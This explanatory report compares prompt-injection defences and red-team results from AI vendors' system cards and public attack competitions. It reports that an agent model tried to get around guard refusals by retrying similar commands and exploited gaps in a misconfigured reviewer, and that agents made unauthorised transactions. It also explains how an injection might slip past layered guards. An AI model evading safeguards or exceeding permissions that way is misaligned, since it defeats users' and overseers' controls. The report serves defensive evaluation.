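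Auto-review is the main guard model for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It reviews certain commands that would run outside a sandbox, blocks the unsafe ones and tells the agent not to try anything similar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, reports how agents react to a refusal. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, tried to get around refusals in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs it exploited gaps in a poorly configured Auto-review. Astra did neither. A guard that blocks only the exact command would have been less effective with GPT-5.6 Sol, even without an attacker.

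OpenAI also trains Astra to follow a confirmation policy, a written instruction on when to ask the user. In workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, while its rate of harmful outcomes of all kinds fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The policy is only a soft boundary. These tests also measure mistakes in difficult tasks more than resistance to injections.

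### Anthropic's probes and auto mode

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, describes two safeguards. Probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag apparent instructions. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, always runs the probes, but auto mode is optional.

Anthropic says the two layers fail independently because the probes examine incoming data and the classifier examines outgoing actions. An attack must get past both, but their errors could still be correlated. For example, text that resembles a routine business procedure might get past the probes and also make the resulting tool call look routine. Anthropic gives no separate results for the two layers, so the correlation between their errors is unknown.

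### What Anthropic's guards added

The Opus 5 card has results with and without guards for coding, computer use (where the agent operates a graphical screen) and browser use. The guards are the probes in the first two settings and auto mode in the browser. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an attack tool from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks from experience, and allowed 200 tries per scenario. The browser test used attacks by professional testers in 129 simulated environments, with ten tries each. The table gives results for models that reason before they act.

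| Setting and model | Successful tries, no guards | Scenarios breached, no guards | Successful tries, guards on | Scenarios breached, guards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
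| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In coding, the probes reduced successful tries by about 70% for both models. The number of breached scenarios fell by two thirds for Opus 5 but only by a third for Opus 4.8, because an attacker with 200 tries needs just one to work. In computer use, the probes cut successful tries by 28% for Opus 4.8 and 54% for Opus 5 but didn't reduce the number of breached scenarios. With Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, they barely changed the success rate in coding (0.45% to 0.41%), and breached scenarios rose from eight to 11.

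Auto mode had by far the largest effect. In the browser test, it reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from about 406 in 1,290 tries to one. The drop could be due to the classifier for tool calls, better probes or an easier test, and Anthropic reports no browser results with the probes alone.

Redesigning the guards greatly reduced successful attacks in an older browser test. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 tries per environment against Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker's success rate was 8.0% against the model alone, 7.6% with the Chrome extension's original guards and 1.4% with the improved guards.

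Opus 5's remaining failures are concentrated in a few scenarios. In computer use, its 0.54% attack success rate represents about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If every attempt had a 0.54% chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have breached about nine of them. An attacker whose target resembles the weak scenario has much better odds than 0.54%, while most other attackers may have no chance of success.

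The card doesn't say whether attackers could revise their texts in response to the probes or to auto mode. In the coding tests, Shade refined its attacks on earlier models, and Anthropic then used it against the new ones in the same scenarios. An attacker who practised on Opus 5 itself might do better. In other respects the test favoured the attacker, who knew the scenarios and risked no detection.

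Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports performance similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

### What OpenAI reports for Astra

OpenAI's automated indirect injection attacks succeeded in 3.77% of queries against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% against Astra. OpenAI based both the training and this test on the same approach, GPT-Red, so the test may favour models trained that way.

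The outside test that OpenAI commissioned from Gray Swan had less favorable results. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks from its public competitions, covering coding, computer use and other tool use. With safeguards on, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 tries succeeded was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over the attackers' goals. OpenAI gives no figure with the safeguards off, so the test doesn't show how much they helped. Astra's lower rate could come from training, safeguards or both.

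TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) notes a similar gap in the previous model's results. Attacks that users typed into the chat (direct injection) rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. A low failure rate for direct injection is therefore weak evidence that an agent can read e-mail safely.

### Why the companies' figures cannot be ranked

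Anthropic's card also has results from a Gray Swan test with 15 tries, which included OpenAI's models. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. In OpenAI's card, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0%. Anthropic used 1,130 attacks, and OpenAI's larger set added attacks from a later competition, which probably explains much of the difference. Since a change of attack set can evidently move a score by several points, a comparison needs both models to face the same attacks. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% therefore don't show that Claude is four times as secure.

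The safeguards also differed. Gray Swan tested Claude models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some. Safeguards were on for Astra. The choice of attacks can also put a model at a disadvantage. Anthropic says Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't directly comparable because participants had attacked that model in the competition that supplied the attack texts.

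The number of tries matters just as much, and a company could choose which rate to put in a headline. Single attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, a tenth of the rate over 15 tries. On an older Gray Swan test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

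Even one company's figures can be hard to compare over time. VentureBeat, citing an earlier system card, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment, with 200 attempts and no safeguards. In the Opus 5 card, however, attacks succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. A stronger attacker or harder scenarios are a more likely explanation than such a large decline in the model, and Anthropic says it routinely updates its tests.

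The company selling an AI system usually chooses the test, runs it and decides what to publish, so a company that publishes detailed failures can look worse than one that publishes none. In a comparison that covered Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for four settings and, in some of them, for different numbers of attack attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks on one kind of tool connection, Meta used AgentDojo, and Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since added results for repeated attempts.

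### Public competitions and outside tests

Public competitions reduce the seller's influence on the results, because outsiders write the attacks and have an incentive to succeed. In spring 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan ran a month-long challenge with 22 anonymous models and $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%, across 44 kinds of harmful behaviour.

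A later competition focused on indirect injection. Participants tried to make an agent do something harmful without the user noticing. This is a harder goal than most benchmarks set, and a realistic one, since a user who notices a strange payment may be able to stop it. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and that every model failed at least once. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes for AI security.

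NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation took part, values such contests because participants invent new attacks under competitive pressure. The companies then reuse the attacks. Gray Swan built the benchmark in Anthropic's card from 28 newer scenarios, keeping the attack texts that worked against many models. Those texts are static, so the benchmark loses some of the competition's value.

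Gemini 4 Argon's results show how large that difference may be. In Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models, it had the best result, a 2.3% chance of failing at least one of 15 different attacks. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind succeeded against the same model in 34% of their cases. The results don't conflict, because their attackers had different tasks and far more tries, but a customer who saw only the tracker would get a much more favorable impression of the model's security.

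The tracker is still the most independent comparison of current models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Gray Swan pays for these assessments and controls the conclusions. Claude models came close behind Gemini, and open models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. Gray Swan works with several of the companies it rates, including Nvidia, yet Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%.

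These comparisons test models more often than complete products. The 94.3% matters to a company that builds its own agent on Nemotron, while someone who uses Claude Cowork also has Anthropic's guards. Anthropic used to report a live contest in which outsiders attacked its latest model for rewards, but it was still setting up the contest for Opus 5 when it published the card. Google invites outside researchers to attack Chrome's agent and offers up to $20,000 for demonstrations that break a security boundary. Such rewards bring in reports of weaknesses, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them because the failed attempts aren't counted.

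### Delay, cost and wrongly blocked tasks

The companies say much less about how much compute and delay their guards add, or how often they wrongly block actions. Astra's card says that monitoring every tool-using run outside OpenAI has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure. In Chrome, the page classifier runs at the same time as the planner, which should hide most of its delay. The critic has to wait for a proposed action. Google Cloud says the critic vetoes hijacked actions "instantly" but gives no measurement. Parker gives no figures for delay, attack success or wrongly blocked actions, and says only that Google will tune the limits on websites to reduce unnecessary friction.

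Anthropic's injection results likewise include no false positive rate and no measure of utility for the probes or auto mode. This is the most important gap in its browser results, because other guards have greatly reduced utility on AgentDojo. Anthropic has a commercial reason to avoid such losses, but its result of zero breaches in 129 scenarios doesn't measure what share of ordinary tasks auto mode interrupts. OpenAI doesn't report how often its confirmation policy makes Astra ask unnecessary questions, which would help show how quickly users might tire of answering.

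### Whether the problem can be solved

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote in its article on Atlas that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared the problem to scams and social engineering, which also persist because the people behind them adapt. OpenAI said it was optimistic that finding attacks faster and improving safeguards would keep reducing the risk.

Seven months later, Anthropic published its browser results for Opus 5. The Decoder's article *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts the result of zero with OpenAI's statement. Defences have improved substantially since that statement. Without guards, the share of successful attempts in the browser test fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. In computer use, VentureBeat reported that attackers with 200 attempts breached 78.6% of scenarios for Opus 4.6 in February, and 57.1%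 with safeguards on. These percentages match 11 and eight scenarios out of 14. Attackers breached one of 14 for Opus 5, though Anthropic may have changed the scenarios in between. Astra's result on Gray Swan's attacks is less than a third of its predecessor's.

However, OpenAI didn't claim that, and zero breaches in 129 scenarios don't refute its actual claim. If the scenarios were a random sample of similar attacks, auto mode could still fail to stop up to about 2.3% of such attacks. With the probes on, attackers also breached four of the 40 coding scenarios. All these tests use injected instructions, so they don't cover case B.

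OpenAI's statement also has limited support, because it is a forecast based on an analogy and the company has an interest in keeping expectations modest. It agrees with David C's argument that language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data, and the newer results don't change that. Training and guards have made successful attacks much rarer. But without guards, a single attempt against Opus 5 still succeeds 0.2% of the time. At that rate, an attacker who e-mailed 10,000 assistants could expect to hijack about 20.
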